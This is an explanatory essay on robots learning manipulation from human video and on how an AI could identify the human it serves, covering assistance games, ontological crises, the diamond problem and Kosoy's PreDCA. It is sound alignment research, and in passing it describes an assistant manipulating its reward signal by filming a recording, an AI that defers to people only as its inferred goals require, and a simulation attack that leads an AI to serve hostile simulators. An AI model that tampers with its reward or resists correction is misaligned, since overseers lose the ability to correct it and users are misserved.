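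Retargeting can also produce training data for a robot that learns to choose its own movements. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos*, tested such a system, WATCH, on a simulated GR1 humanoid. They retargeted three human demonstrations of each task and varied the scenes, which gave 253 robot training episodes.

Before this robot training, the model had learned from about 11 million pairs of short human clips. For each pair, it received the video and recorded motion from one clip, along with the first frame of a second clip with similar activity. It had to predict how the person in the second clip would move and what the camera would show. The rooms and people often differed between the two clips, so copying the first video's appearance helped little.

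At test time, the robot received a demonstration of the task it had to perform. The table gives its success rates with and without training on human pairs.

| Test | Without human pairs | With human pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks and scenes | 75.0% | 91.7% |
| New objects and appearance | 29.4% | 72.5% |
| New room layout | 18.3% | 40.8% |
| Average | 40.9% | 68.3% |

A newer base model also improved, from 59.8% to 77.7%. In another test, Park and colleagues doubled the speed of the demonstrations so that the robot could not keep up. The average was 54.1% with human pairs and 30.7% without. Pretraining on the same human videos one at a time gave 30.3%, so the gain in this test came from the pairing. The tasks are kitchen jobs such as turning on a tap, so the results are little evidence about walking or balance.

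### Repainting the arm

Retargeting supplies robot actions, but the video still shows a human arm where the robot's camera will show its gripper. Phantom, a 2025 method by Marion Lepert, Jiaying Fang and Jeannette Bohg, edits the video to remove this difference. According to *Bridging the Embodiment Gap* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Phantom erases the human hand, fills in the background, and then draws a computer model of the robot that follows the hand's recorded motion.

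Li and colleagues object that the drawn robot looks pasted on and wrongly lit. They propose a successor built on an existing video generator. One network turns the instruction, the hand's path and the object's path into a task code, $z_t$. Another turns a picture of the hand or gripper into a body code, $z_b$. The system learns to rebuild each video from its own two codes. To convert a human video, the user keeps the task code and replaces the body code with one made from a picture of the robot.

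Rebuilding videos would not by itself keep information about the body out of the task code. Li and colleagues therefore add a penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E_{\text{same video}}\big[\log q(z_b\mid z_t)\big]-\mathbb E_{\text{shuffled}}\big[\log q(z_b\mid z_t)\big].$$

Here $q$ is a network that predicts the body code from the task code. If the task code contains no information about the body, $q$ does equally well on true and shuffled pairs, and the penalty is zero. The penalty carries the same risk as the domain classifier of Stadie and colleagues. If only people pour and only robots grasp in the training videos, the task reveals the body, so the penalty favours a task code that doesn't distinguish pouring from grasping.

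The new method scored 1,470 on a standard measure of how far generated video departs from real video (lower is better), compared with 1,576 for a general-purpose video editor and 1,948 for Phantom. The evidence that this realism helps a robot is weaker. In a simulated grasping task, a policy trained on the new method's videos had a prediction error of 0.189, compared with 0.201 for a method that aligns human and robot data without repainting. The comparison uses prediction error instead of success rates and leaves out Phantom.

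Xu and colleagues use repainting only during training. They made nearly five million pairs, each with a human image and a version in which a rendered robot replaces the human. One encoder learns to give the repainted image the same features as the original. A second encoder learns to give real robot images the same features as rendered images of the robot in the same pose. The robot can then work from its ordinary camera images. The researchers report that human recordings replaced up to 80% of the robot demonstrations otherwise needed.

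A simpler option is to paint the hand in random colours, so that the policy can't rely on how skin looks. With this method and a few robot recordings, Zhang and colleagues reached an average score of 0.88 on four tasks, against 0.51 for a policy trained on 20 robot recordings per task and no human video. Each score comes from only ten runs per task. Human demonstrations were also much faster to record. For stacking, 100 human demonstrations took 15 minutes, while 20 robot demonstrations took 40.

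### Following the object

A robot can also ignore the hand and copy what happens to the object, as JABBERWOCKY did with coloured blocks. Let $O_t$ be the position and orientation of the object at time $t$, and $G_t$ those of the gripper, both written as transformation matrices. If the robot takes hold at time 0 and the object doesn't slip, then

$$G_t=O_t\,O_0^{-1}\,G_0 .$$

The object's path in the video thus determines the gripper's path, whichever grasp the robot chooses. But it doesn't determine how the robot should approach or grasp the object. Xu and colleagues note that software has trouble tracking objects that bend or have moving parts. Domae and colleagues point out that with a different gripper, the object may slip even when the planned path is the same.

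HumanEgo uses both the hand and the object. It records the hand's pose $H$ in the object's own coordinates, as $O^{-1}H$. If the camera moves, the same transformation $C$ applies to both poses, and it cancels:

$$(CO)^{-1}(CH)=O^{-1}H .$$

The system also erases the human arm and draws a simple virtual gripper in its place. Wang and colleagues trained it on 30 minutes of human video per task, with no robot data. On a real robot, it succeeded in 92.5% of trials across four tasks, including unstacking cups and watering flowers. Five other methods that learn from human video averaged between 1.9% and 45.0%. The team reimplemented all five, so their original developers might have achieved better results, but the methods used the same data and tracking software as the team's system.

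A test on the flower-watering task separates the effect of appearance from the effect of geometry.

| What the policy received | Success |
|---|---|
| Unedited human video | 7.5% |
| Video with the arm erased and a virtual gripper drawn in | 20% |
| Robot images, with no difference in appearance | 32.5% |
| Hand–object geometry without the image | 75% |
| Unedited human video and hand–object geometry | 85% |
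| Edited video and hand–object geometry | 95% |

Even perfect repainting would probably not have been enough, because the policy reached only 32.5% with real robot images. A policy trained on 30 minutes of video has little chance to learn depth and spatial relations from pixels, though one with far more training might need less help.

### Treating a person as another robot

Kareer and colleagues tested a model with much more training. They started from $\pi_{0.5}$, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, and added 14 hours of human recordings, including five hours of egg sorting. The people kept their hands in view of the head camera and, in the main version, also wore a camera on each wrist, like the cameras on the robot's arms.

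Software reconstructed the head camera's path and the positions of 17 hand keypoints. From points on the palm, middle finger and ring finger, it calculated a position and orientation that stood in for the robot's *end effector*, the tool at the end of its arm. If $s_0$ is the present pose and $s_i$ the pose $i$ steps later, the action is the pose relative to the present one:

$$a_i=s_0^{-1}s_i .$$

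A hand and a gripper that each move 10 cm forward have the same action. Similarly, the movement of the head camera stood in for the movement of a robot's wheeled base.

The recordings contain no estimate of the grip because Kareer and colleagues considered it too hard to judge how open a hand is while it handles an object. The model therefore learned when to open and close the gripper from robot data only.

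They also labelled each short stretch of video with a subtask describing what each arm was doing, such as picking up a spice bottle. The model learned to predict the subtask from the images and the overall instruction, then to predict the motion from the images and the subtask. Half of the final training data came from people and half from the robot's own recordings of the most similar task. The table compares this mix with training on the robot data alone.

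| Task | Shown only in the human data | Measure | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spice rack | The test kitchen | Runs with every bottle on the rack | 32% | 71% |
| Dresser | The test bedroom | Runs with both items put away correctly | 25% | 50% |
| Bussing (clearing a table) | New objects, such as kitchen tools | Score for correctly placed items | 53 | 63 |
| Egg sorting | The rule of sorting by colour | Sorting accuracy | 57% | 78% |

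Each experiment had 20 to 40 runs. If the runs were independent, the spice-rack gain is 2.7 to 3.8 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The dresser gain is only 1.7 to 2.4 standard errors.

In the egg task, the robot trained without human data placed eggs in the cartons at random. With human data, it put an average of four more eggs in the right place. A rise in accuracy from 57% to 78% would add only about 2.5 correct eggs out of twelve, so the robot probably also placed more eggs overall. No separate planner chose subtasks during this test, so the motion part of the model must have learned from the human recordings which carton to move towards.

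Whether human data helped depended on how varied the model's pretraining had been. Kareer and colleagues repeated the experiment with versions pretrained on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the variety of scenes and tasks in their robot data. Adding human data did not help at 0% or 25%. At 50%, it still did not help on the dresser task and may have hurt performance. It clearly helped at 75% and 100%, and the gains were larger when pretraining also included other kinds of robot.

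More pretraining improved the robot's ability to use human recordings that show that brown eggs go on the right. Without those recordings, its egg-sorting performance soon stopped improving, because packing eggs alone does not teach the robot this rule.

Kareer and colleagues also compared human data with new recordings from the target robot. Human data was nearly as good on the egg and dresser tasks. On the bussing task, the score was 25% with human data alone and 65% with data from the target robot. They do not explain how the 25% relates to the 63 in the main test, where half of the data came from a robot. Data from a different robot arm also helped with bussing, but less than the target robot's own data.

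### What the designers still aligned

Kareer and colleagues say their method has no explicit alignment, meaning that they used no special training loss or transfer method to bring human and robot data together. They also write that they "aim to roughly align the action representations", and several of their design choices contribute to this alignment.

- They chose which part of the hand corresponds to the gripper and expressed both motions in the same relative coordinates.
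- They put cameras on people's wrists to imitate the robot's cameras. This helped on the dresser and bussing tasks and made little difference on the other two.
- They recorded people in repeated episodes, in the style of robot data, and described the actions of both in words.
- They paired each human task with the closest robot task in training.

In Nehaniv and Dautenhahn's terms, the designers supplied most of the relation between actions and left the model to learn the relation between states. This made the model's task considerably easier. In the three-cell example, fixing the actions in advance left only one relation that gave each cell exactly one partner. Similarly, a model that matched a hand near the left carton with a gripper near the right one would often predict the wrong movement, and training would correct the mismatch.

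The experiments therefore support the claim that a well-trained model can learn which human scenes correspond to which robot scenes once someone has defined which movements correspond. This is a narrower claim than the phrase "no explicit alignment" suggests. All of the experiments use the shared action format, so they do not show that a model could learn the whole correspondence without it.

### What a plot of features can show

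To explain the transfer, Kareer and colleagues compared the model's embeddings of human and robot data. They averaged the first 200 output embeddings for each observation and plotted the averages in two dimensions using t-SNE. The human and robot points formed separate groups with little pretraining, but overlapped more as pretraining became more varied.

The method works by trying to keep neighbours together. It converts the distances between the original embeddings into probabilities $p_{ij}$, which are high for close neighbours, and places points $y_i$ on the page so as to minimise

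$$\sum_{i\ne j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k\ne l}(1+\|y_k-y_l\|^2)^{-1}} .$$

The penalty is large for plotting true neighbours far apart but small for plotting distant points close together. Overlap in the plot is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the distance between two groups has no fixed meaning.

Even when the human and robot points really overlap, the correspondence can be wrong, because a feature can still have opposite meanings for the two bodies, as it can with a domain classifier. Suppose a model represents a white egg as 0 and a brown egg as 1 when the image shows a human hand, but does the reverse when it shows a gripper. With equal numbers of white and brown eggs, the human and robot points overlap perfectly, but the robot could put every egg in the wrong carton.

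The egg-sorting score is better evidence that the match is right, because a robot with the reversed code would do worse than chance. Even together, the plots and scores don't establish that the overlap causes the transfer, because varied pretraining could improve the overlap and the transfer separately.

*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that alignment between human and robot features causes transfer. The study measured the separation between the two sets of features as the distance between their averages divided by the spread within each group. It compared a vision-language-action model with a *world-action model*, which predicts future video as well as actions. As human data was added, the separation shrank in the vision-language-action model but not consistently in the world-action model. Yet the world-action model's predictions also improved, and it had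 the lower error and the higher success rate. The vision-language-action model gained more from extra human data, so alignment may help, but it was not necessary for transfer.

This measure would also miss the reversed egg code, since the averages are the same in both cases. In a more informative test, Park and colleagues changed the demonstration given to WATCH and measured the error in its predicted actions. The error was 0.0322 with a matching demonstration, 0.0335 with a similar motion recorded elsewhere and 0.0367 with a different task. Only the last increase was statistically significant. The model therefore relied more on what the demonstrator was doing than on where the demonstration was recorded.

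### How much help a robot needs

HumanEgo needs no robot data, while Kareer and colleagues found that human data did not help without varied robot pretraining. These results are compatible because HumanEgo calculates the relation between hand and object, so its policy does not have to learn it from images. However, it needs a separate policy for each task and software that can recognise each object. Kareer and colleagues' model works directly from images but first needs a large amount of robot experience.

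*HOST* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that explicit alignment still helps a large model. The robot watches one human video of a new task, then attempts the task without further training. It succeeded in 62% of trials on average, compared with 56% for the best alternative trained on 50 robot demonstrations of each task.

Like XIRL, HOST matches recordings by stage of the task instead of by clock time. It estimates how far the robot has progressed, predicts what the robot's cameras should see as the task continues, and then chooses actions that would produce that view. Chen and colleagues tested how much the matching matters.

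| How the model uses the human video | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Receives the whole video | 21% |
| Receives the part at the same clock time | 29% |
| Receives the part at the same stage of the task | 45% |
| Also learns to predict the next stage shown in the video | 62% |

This shows that alignment by design can triple a robot's success rate, even for a model trained on 193,462 robot recordings. The training also included 5,847 human videos, each paired with robot recordings of the same task. The result does not refute Kareer and colleagues, because their model trained on hours of human data for each new task, while HOST has to work from a single recording.

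HOST supports Kareer and colleagues' finding that earlier robot experience helps. A version trained only on the human–robot pairs did poorly, and success rose steadily as Chen and colleagues added robot recordings. Variety in the human data also helps. Yuan and colleagues found that training on human video from a single source gave wrist-position errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large as training on a similar amount from several sources. Park and colleagues' method scored 68.3% with matching clips from many sources, but 58.6% when each clip had only its best match from the same source.

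The studies differ more on how useful human data is. In a bread-serving test with HumanEgo, the same policy succeeded 95% of the time after training on 30 minutes of human video and 65% of the time after training on 30 minutes of remote-controlled robot data. People work faster than remote-controlled robots, and their demonstrations were smoother and more varied. Kareer and colleagues, however, found that human data was at best about as useful as data from the target robot.

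Adding more human video produced modest gains. Yuan and colleagues kept the robot data fixed and increased the human data a hundredfold, to about 1,850 hours. Success in a simulated kitchen rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for the other. With 240 trials per result, each gain is only a little over one standard error. Predictions of wrist position improved more consistently, with errors 10% to 20% lower.

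Success rates also leave out the work people do on each robot. Domae and colleagues recommend reporting how often someone had to recalibrate a camera, stop an unsafe movement or reset the scene. HumanEgo, for instance, runs on three kinds of arm without retraining, but someone must first measure where the camera is relative to each arm.

### Force, touch and fine grip

Robots learn where to move their hands from human video much better than they learn what to do with their fingers. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, more human data reduced errors in wrist position but did not consistently improve wrist rotation or fingertip pose. They suggest that hand-tracking errors hide small movements more than large ones. A robot's fingers may also need different adjustments from a person's to keep hold of the same object.

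Force is even harder, because it is often invisible. Fingers resting lightly on a 45 mm egg and fingers squeezing it hard are both about 45 mm apart. Suppose a gripper pushes with 1 newton for every millimetre by which its commanded opening is smaller than the object. A command of 43 mm then holds the egg with 2 newtons. A 5 mm error in hand tracking would change the command to either 38 mm, which squeezes the egg with 7 newtons, or 48 mm, which is too wide to grip it.

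Current systems mostly work around this. Kareer and colleagues take the grip from robot data, which may be one reason human data did so much worse than robot data on bussing, where the objects were new. HumanEgo uses a grip that is either open or closed and assumes an object never slips or turns in the hand. Wang and colleagues report that HumanEgo's precision levels off at about 1 cm, which is enough to serve bread but too coarse for many assembly tasks.

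Recovering from a bad grip is another weak point. Domae and colleagues sorted 21 systems and groups of methods by the main work each leaves to be done on a new robot, and none fell under safe stopping and recovery. They attribute this to the problem being neglected rather than solved. There are some exceptions in practice, such as HOST, whose success rate fell by only nine percentage points when a person moved an object while it was working.

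Chen and colleagues propose recording touch with sensor gloves, which would supply information that video lacks. But a glove and a robot's fingertip measure contact in different places and on different scales. As Domae and colleagues point out, the same reading on another robot can result from a different contact, so designers would need a correspondence for touch as well as movement.

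## Identifying the human when the model of the world can change

A robot that has learned to sort eggs from a video of a woman doing it can sort eggs for anyone, and no longer needs the video or the woman. But a machine that is supposed to help her must be able to identify which part of the world she is for as long as it works for her, because what counts as help depends on what she wants, and that may change.

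### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use coffee to illustrate the difference between adopting a person's goal and serving it. People's morning behaviour often shows that they want coffee, and a robot could learn this through inverse reinforcement learning. If the robot then took the learned reward function as its own, it would want coffee for itself. In their formulation, the robot's fixed aim is instead to maximise the person's reward, so when it learns that the person likes coffee, it makes coffee for them.

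Their formal model, now usually called an assistance game, has two players, a human H and a robot R:

$$M=\langle S,\{A^H,A^R\},T,\{\Theta,R\},P_0,\gamma\rangle .$$

$S$, $T$ and $\gamma$ mean the same as in an ordinary decision process, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the sets of actions available to H and R. At every step both players receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where the parameter $\theta \in \Theta$ describes what the human wants. Only H observes $\theta$ at the start, but both players know the distribution $P_0$ over the starting state and $\theta$.

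Because the players share the reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, H wants paperclips, worth $\theta$ each, and staples, worth $1-\theta$ each. H first makes two items, and R then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta=0.52$. If H worked alone, the best choice would be two paperclips, worth 1.04. But R could take this as a strong preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If H makes one of each instead, H gives up 0.04 but can lead R to make 50 of each, worth 50.

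A robot in this game can be wrong about what H wants, but H's identity is given. The robot observes each of H's actions as an item from the list $A^H$, so it never has to decide whether a stumble was an action. In the office example, the state of the world is the number of paperclips and staples that H owns, so the description of the world also refers to H. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play its part in an optimal pair of policies while tracking only the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$.

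We could add a second hidden variable indicating which of $k$ candidates is the human. The number of hidden states would grow from $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ to $k\cdot|S|\cdot|\Theta|$, which is manageable for two people in a kitchen. But someone would still have to list the candidates and define each one's actions using the variables in the robot's model.

Later work has made the game larger and easier to solve, but it still starts with a labelled human player. *AssistanceZero* (2025) uses an environment with about $10^{400}$ possible goals, whereas earlier experiments had around ten or fewer reward parameters. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's private information change from round to round. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the robot sees the human's action before choosing its own.

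### The same problem without a labelled human

Now suppose the machine predicts its observations with a model that it learned itself. The model has hidden states $Z$, a rule for how they change and a rule for how they produce observations. The designers chose the training method, but they did not choose what the states stand for. Before the machine can play an assistance game, it needs a procedure that takes any such model and finds three things:

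- the part of $Z$ that represents the person meant, as opposed to her twin or a recording of her;
- which changes in that part are her actions, as opposed to things that happen to her;
- the same person and the same kinds of action in a new model $Z'$, when $Z'$ replaces $Z$.

Detecting a person in an image does not identify her in the machine's model of the world. A detector can draw a perfect box around the woman at the counter, but the box disappears when she leaves the room, and the machine must still serve her. The box also does not determine which hidden states produced those pixels. The model might have no separate state for her, only one for "breakfast is under way" that covers the woman, the kettle and the eggs together.

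When the model of the world changes, the person has to be found in both the old model and the new one. This task also differs from mapping limbs between two bodies, which starts with a description of each body.

### Translating a goal into a new model

A separate body of research addresses the third requirement. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal refers to states of its model of the world. If the agent adopts a better model, the goal may no longer mean anything.

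One way to avoid this is to define the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does this by maximising the values on a reward channel. De Blanc objects that the signal is only a proxy for what we care about, and that the agent may manipulate it. For example, an assistant that had to maximise camera images of a contented user could play a recording in front of its own camera.

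De Blanc instead translates the goal. Let $O_0$ be the old model and $O_1$ the new one, each with a finite number of hidden states. A function $U$ gives the value of each old state. If a map $\phi$ assigns each new state to an old one, the composite $U\circ\phi$ gives the value of each new state. The map can also be probabilistic, giving each new state a probability distribution over old states.

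The map should depend on how the models work and not on the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, it should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should match them nearly exactly. To find such a map, de Blanc adds a second one, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones, which need not be a true inverse. For each action $x$, the matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of the next state, and $A$ gives the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The two maps should make this total as small as possible:

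$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big)+D\big(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi\big)+\sum_x D\big(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big)+D\big(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}\big).$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, summed over the columns of the matrices. The first term compares two ways of predicting the result of an action in the new model. One uses the new model directly. The other translates the state into the old model, predicts there and translates the result back. The second term checks that translated states lead to the right sensor readings, and the last two terms repeat both checks in the other direction. (The sensor terms here follow de Blanc's description in words, because those in the printed formula have matrices of incompatible sizes.)

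De Blanc tests the method on a corridor. The agent models the corridor as four squares in a row, and its goal is to stand on the rightmost one. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search found several solutions, and the table shows the best map from ten runs. The added last column applies the same map to a different goal.

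| New square | Matching old square | Value if the goal was old square 4 | Value if the goal had been old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent still aims to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The ends are easy to match between the old and new models because the agent can observe them.

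The maps are less reliable in the middle of the corridor. If the agent stands on new square 2 and steps right, the first map takes it to old square 2, the step leads to old square 3, and the second map returns new square 4 with a probability of 72% and the correct answer, new square 3, with a probability of 28%. No map could get every step right, because a four-square corridor has too few squares. These errors did no harm here, but they would matter if the goal referred to something that sensors pick out less clearly. It is hard to say what a machine should do with a state that only half matches its user.

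The method also keeps the sensor readings and actions fixed, so it does not cover a robot that gets a new camera. De Blanc leaves this case open, along with continuous models and time steps of different lengths. He also notes that the computation is not feasible for large models.

Two further limits matter more for identifying a person. First, a programmer must understand the old model well enough to write $U$, which we can't assume when the machine learned that model itself. Second, the method can't distinguish interchangeable states. If the old model contained twins who looked alike to the sensors and behaved alike, a map that swapped them would score as well as the correct one. Mirror-image solutions tie for the same reason when a learner matches two tasks by structure.

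### Diamonds, carbon and programmers

The best-known example of a goal whose object can no longer be identified is making diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, discusses how to build a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Diamond seems easy to define as carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms.

Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. In their AI's model, every atom is a basic object with a type number, and carbon is type 6. The AI's goal is to maximise the number of type-6 objects bonded to exactly four other type-6 objects. Then experiments reveal protons, neutrons and quantum effects. A sensible agent would conclude that type-6 objects had always been atoms with six protons, and keep pursuing the same goal. Arbital calls this utility rebinding and reports no formula for it.

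Without such a formula, the AI's behavior depends on which models it can consider. If it can only consider universes made of basic atoms, the simplest one that fits the new experiments contains an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the AI's camera. The AI would then try to produce diamonds in the imagined world outside that computer.

New physics is an extreme case. According to Arbital, the problem will probably start much earlier, when a machine merely finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. A practical model also describes the same thing at several levels. It might describe an aeroplane by its wings for aerodynamics and by its atoms for chemistry, and the goal has to apply at every level.

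Some cases have no correct answer in the old model. Carbon-14 has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon and forms the same bonds, and the original goal doesn't specify whether it counts. Arbital compares this with asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. Once we describe minds by their parts, we find creatures with only some of those parts, and we have to decide how much we care about them. A rule for finding "the human" in a new model would also involve such decisions.

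An obvious precaution is to have the AI ask its programmers when it is unsure, but this requires a definition of "programmer". If that definition refers to things made of carbon atoms, it fails at the same moment as the definition of diamond. Arbital suggests that the AI might identify its programmers as the agents who caused its code to exist, and diamonds as the causes of pictures that people have labelled "diamond". Both require a model in which the AI can look up causes.

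A commenter on the article objects that the problem arises only because the goal is written directly in terms of the model. An AI has to learn what a programmer is from its observations anyway, and it could use the same method again under a new theory of physics. Its beliefs about programmers might even help it choose the new theory. This is a good objection to any proposal that defines people by their atoms. Children learn who their parents are without knowing chemistry, and they still recognize them after learning it. But the objection assumes that the AI learned the right concept the first time. If it learned "programmer" from video calls, the concept might cover the person, her image on the screen or the account she logs in with, and the AI would repeat any mistake if it used the same method again.

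### Looking for agents

If a machine can't look up "human" in its model, it could try looking for things that pursue goals. However, behaviour alone does not single out one agent, because almost any process can be described as pursuing some goal. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score a system by how much better than chance we can predict its behaviour if we assume that it is optimising something. They point out that if we allow complicated enough goals, every deterministic system, even a kettle, gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The score becomes informative only when somebody limits the goals to chosen variables, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese. Even then, the woman in the kitchen is not the only candidate, because the cat, thermostat and robot in the room also pursue goals, as do the family and company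 she belongs to.

An experiment can rule out some of these. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In its example, a mouse on ice steps left or right and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, the mouse starts stepping left. A rock that perfectly blocks a pipe does not change shape when somebody widens the pipe. A thermostat does not adapt if its heater starts to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its designers together pass the test.

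This test depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithms work out which of the given variables are decisions and which are goals, but do not choose the variables. If a model leaves out a decision and includes its direct effects, the method labels the effects as decisions. A model with a variable for the kitchen light but none for the woman's choice to switch it on could therefore make the light look like an agent. With sensible variables, the method could help a machine tell a person from a rock, but it fails on the assistance game. Because the human and the robot share one reward, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, so the machine could not use it to work out which of two cooperating agents to serve. The researchers leave separating the two to future work.

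### Kosoy's proposal: start from the AI's own origin

Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), proposed in 2022, is an attempt to define the user without taking a human player or a fixed set of variables as given. It describes mathematically what an AI should optimise, though parts of it are still informal.

PreDCA depends on infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy explained in episode 14 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022) as a theory of learning when the true environment may not be among the hypotheses the learner considers. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, extends the theory to agents that are part of the universe they reason about. Each of an agent's hypotheses covers both the physical world and the results of computations, and different hypotheses can describe the physical world in different terms. An operation called the bridge transform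 then determines, roughly, which computations the universe is running.

The test for whether a computation is running is counterfactual. For example, if the universe would look different had a program that checks whether a certain number is prime given the opposite answer, then something in the universe is running that program. This framework also counts people as computations. The same computation can run in a world of atoms or a world of quantum fields, so PreDCA would deal with a change of model by having the AI look for the same computation in both.

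**Detecting agents.** The AI next needs to know which programs are agents. PreDCA measures how well a program $G$ serves a possible goal $U$ compared with a policy $\pi$ chosen at random:

$$g(G\mid U)=-\log_2\Pr_{\pi}\big[\,U(\pi)\ge U(G)\,\big].$$

Here $U(\pi)$ is the value obtained if $\pi$ replaces $G$'s own policy. If few random policies would do as well, $g$ is large. The score for being an agent is $g(G\mid U)-K(U)$, where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the goal.

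To illustrate the subtraction with an original example, suppose a woman sorts twelve eggs into two cartons by colour. A random policy would get all twelve right once in 4,096 tries, so $g$ is 12 bits. If "sort by colour" takes 5 bits to describe, the score is 7. If we instead describe her goal as putting each egg in the specific carton it went into, $g$ is still 12 bits, but listing the cartons also takes 12 bits, so the score is zero. With 120 eggs, the scores would be 115 and zero. Crediting the kettle with the goal of behaving like that kettle fails for the same reason.

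A program also determines what she would do in situations that never arose, so her program would determine whether she sorts by colour or by size even if the video does not show which. But the AI does not observe her program and would have to infer it from what it has seen, which many programs fit. Under one reading of PreDCA, it would choose the most agent-like of these programs.

An agent $H$ is a *precursor* of the AI if $H$ could have followed another policy under which the AI's code would never have run. The engineer who started the program is a precursor because she could have gone home instead. Her manager, who could have cancelled the project, and a cat that could have pulled out the plug are also precursors. A child born after the AI started is not a precursor, because the code was already running. This definition makes Arbital's suggestion about the causes of the code more precise,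 and it prevents the AI from creating an easily satisfied agent and treating that agent as its user.

The definition has a technical gap. In Kosoy's theory, we can ask what would happen if $H$ acted differently only when the hypothesis leaves $H$'s action open. If a hypothesis implies that the engineer certainly starts the AI, asking what would happen if she didn't leads to a contradiction, and the test may miss her even though she is the clearest precursor. Kosoy proposed also testing slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis that leave her choice open.

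The AI then sorts the precursors into humans, harmless others such as animals and earlier AIs, and possibly hostile agents. The last group matters because of an attack described by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which a distant civilisation could run many simulations of the AI so that the AI thinks it is probably inside one. The simulators would then be precursors, and the AI might end up serving them. PreDCA discards any hypothesis that contains such a precursor. Kosoy suggested using measures of intelligence and a rough model of human neuroscience to classify agents, but had no concrete plan for a good enough classifier.

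Finally, the AI assists the human precursors by combining their goals and acting on the result. It uses the goals they had before it could influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what people want.

### Objections and replies

Kosoy herself named several weaknesses, including possible holes in the definition of a precursor and the missing classifier. Another is that once the AI is confident it has found its precursors and their goals, it will defer to people only as far as those goals require. If it has identified the wrong agent, the right person may be unable to correct it.

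A published critique adds that the bridge transform detects more than just running programs. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a mathematical theory and another searches for proof that there is none. Only one can succeed, so a universe that runs the first also contains information about the second. The critic imagines a program that simulates a person who gets an electric shock if the first search succeeds, and that reports only whether the person screamed. If its output matches that of a harmless search, the AI might conclude that a person exists wherever somebody runs the harmless search.

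Kosoy replied that a real or simulated person involves many other computations, namely everything the person does along the way, and that the universe would contain the results of those too. A computer running only the search contains none of them, so the AI would not find a person there. This answers the example well and suggests that the method would recognise a person by a lot of connected activity, as we would want.

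The second objection is to a requirement the framework originally placed on values, that running more computations never makes the world worse. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. But most people think additional suffering makes a world worse. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy called this apparent contradiction the strongest objection to the theory and said that every solution she knew had a strange philosophical consequence.

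The third objection is about simulators. The critic argued that the AI has to search a vast space of hypotheses, and that a model of human cognition would have to be extremely precise to exclude every hostile agent that resembles a person. Kosoy responded that she no longer thought such a model was necessary. In her revised view, the AI identifies its user by the tight causal loop between them, in which each quickly sees and responds to what the other does. An agent counts as a user if the loop is tight enough, and the AI discards any hypothesis with no user or more than one.

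The critic asked whether a simulator could loosen the loop so that the real user no longer qualified. Kosoy said it could not, because a simulation that fools the AI has to reproduce everything the AI sees, including the user's responses to it. The critic then suggested that tiny changes in places the AI can't observe, such as parts of the user's brain, might delay the signals. Kosoy answered that a small delay would still leave the user inside the threshold.

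She was more worried that a simulation might contain a copy of the user too crude to register as an agent, which could leave the simulator as the only candidate. The definition may then have to allow for "coarse-grained" agents, and nobody has worked out how.

Kosoy compares the search for a general defence with cryptography, where some protocols resist every attack within a stated model. A defence can therefore be possible even when there are many attacks. But cryptographers can prove security because the protocol, the secret and the attacker's abilities are all exactly defined. PreDCA still lacks some of the corresponding definitions, so the defence remains a research aim.

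### The revised version

Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) presents a revised protocol called Physicalist Superimitation, since renamed Computational Superimitation. "Superimitation" means pursuing another agent's goals significantly better than that agent does. For each hypothesis, the AI identifies all agents, identifies the user among them and infers that user's goal. It discards hypotheses with no user or more than one, then chooses the policy with the highest expected value across the remaining hypotheses.

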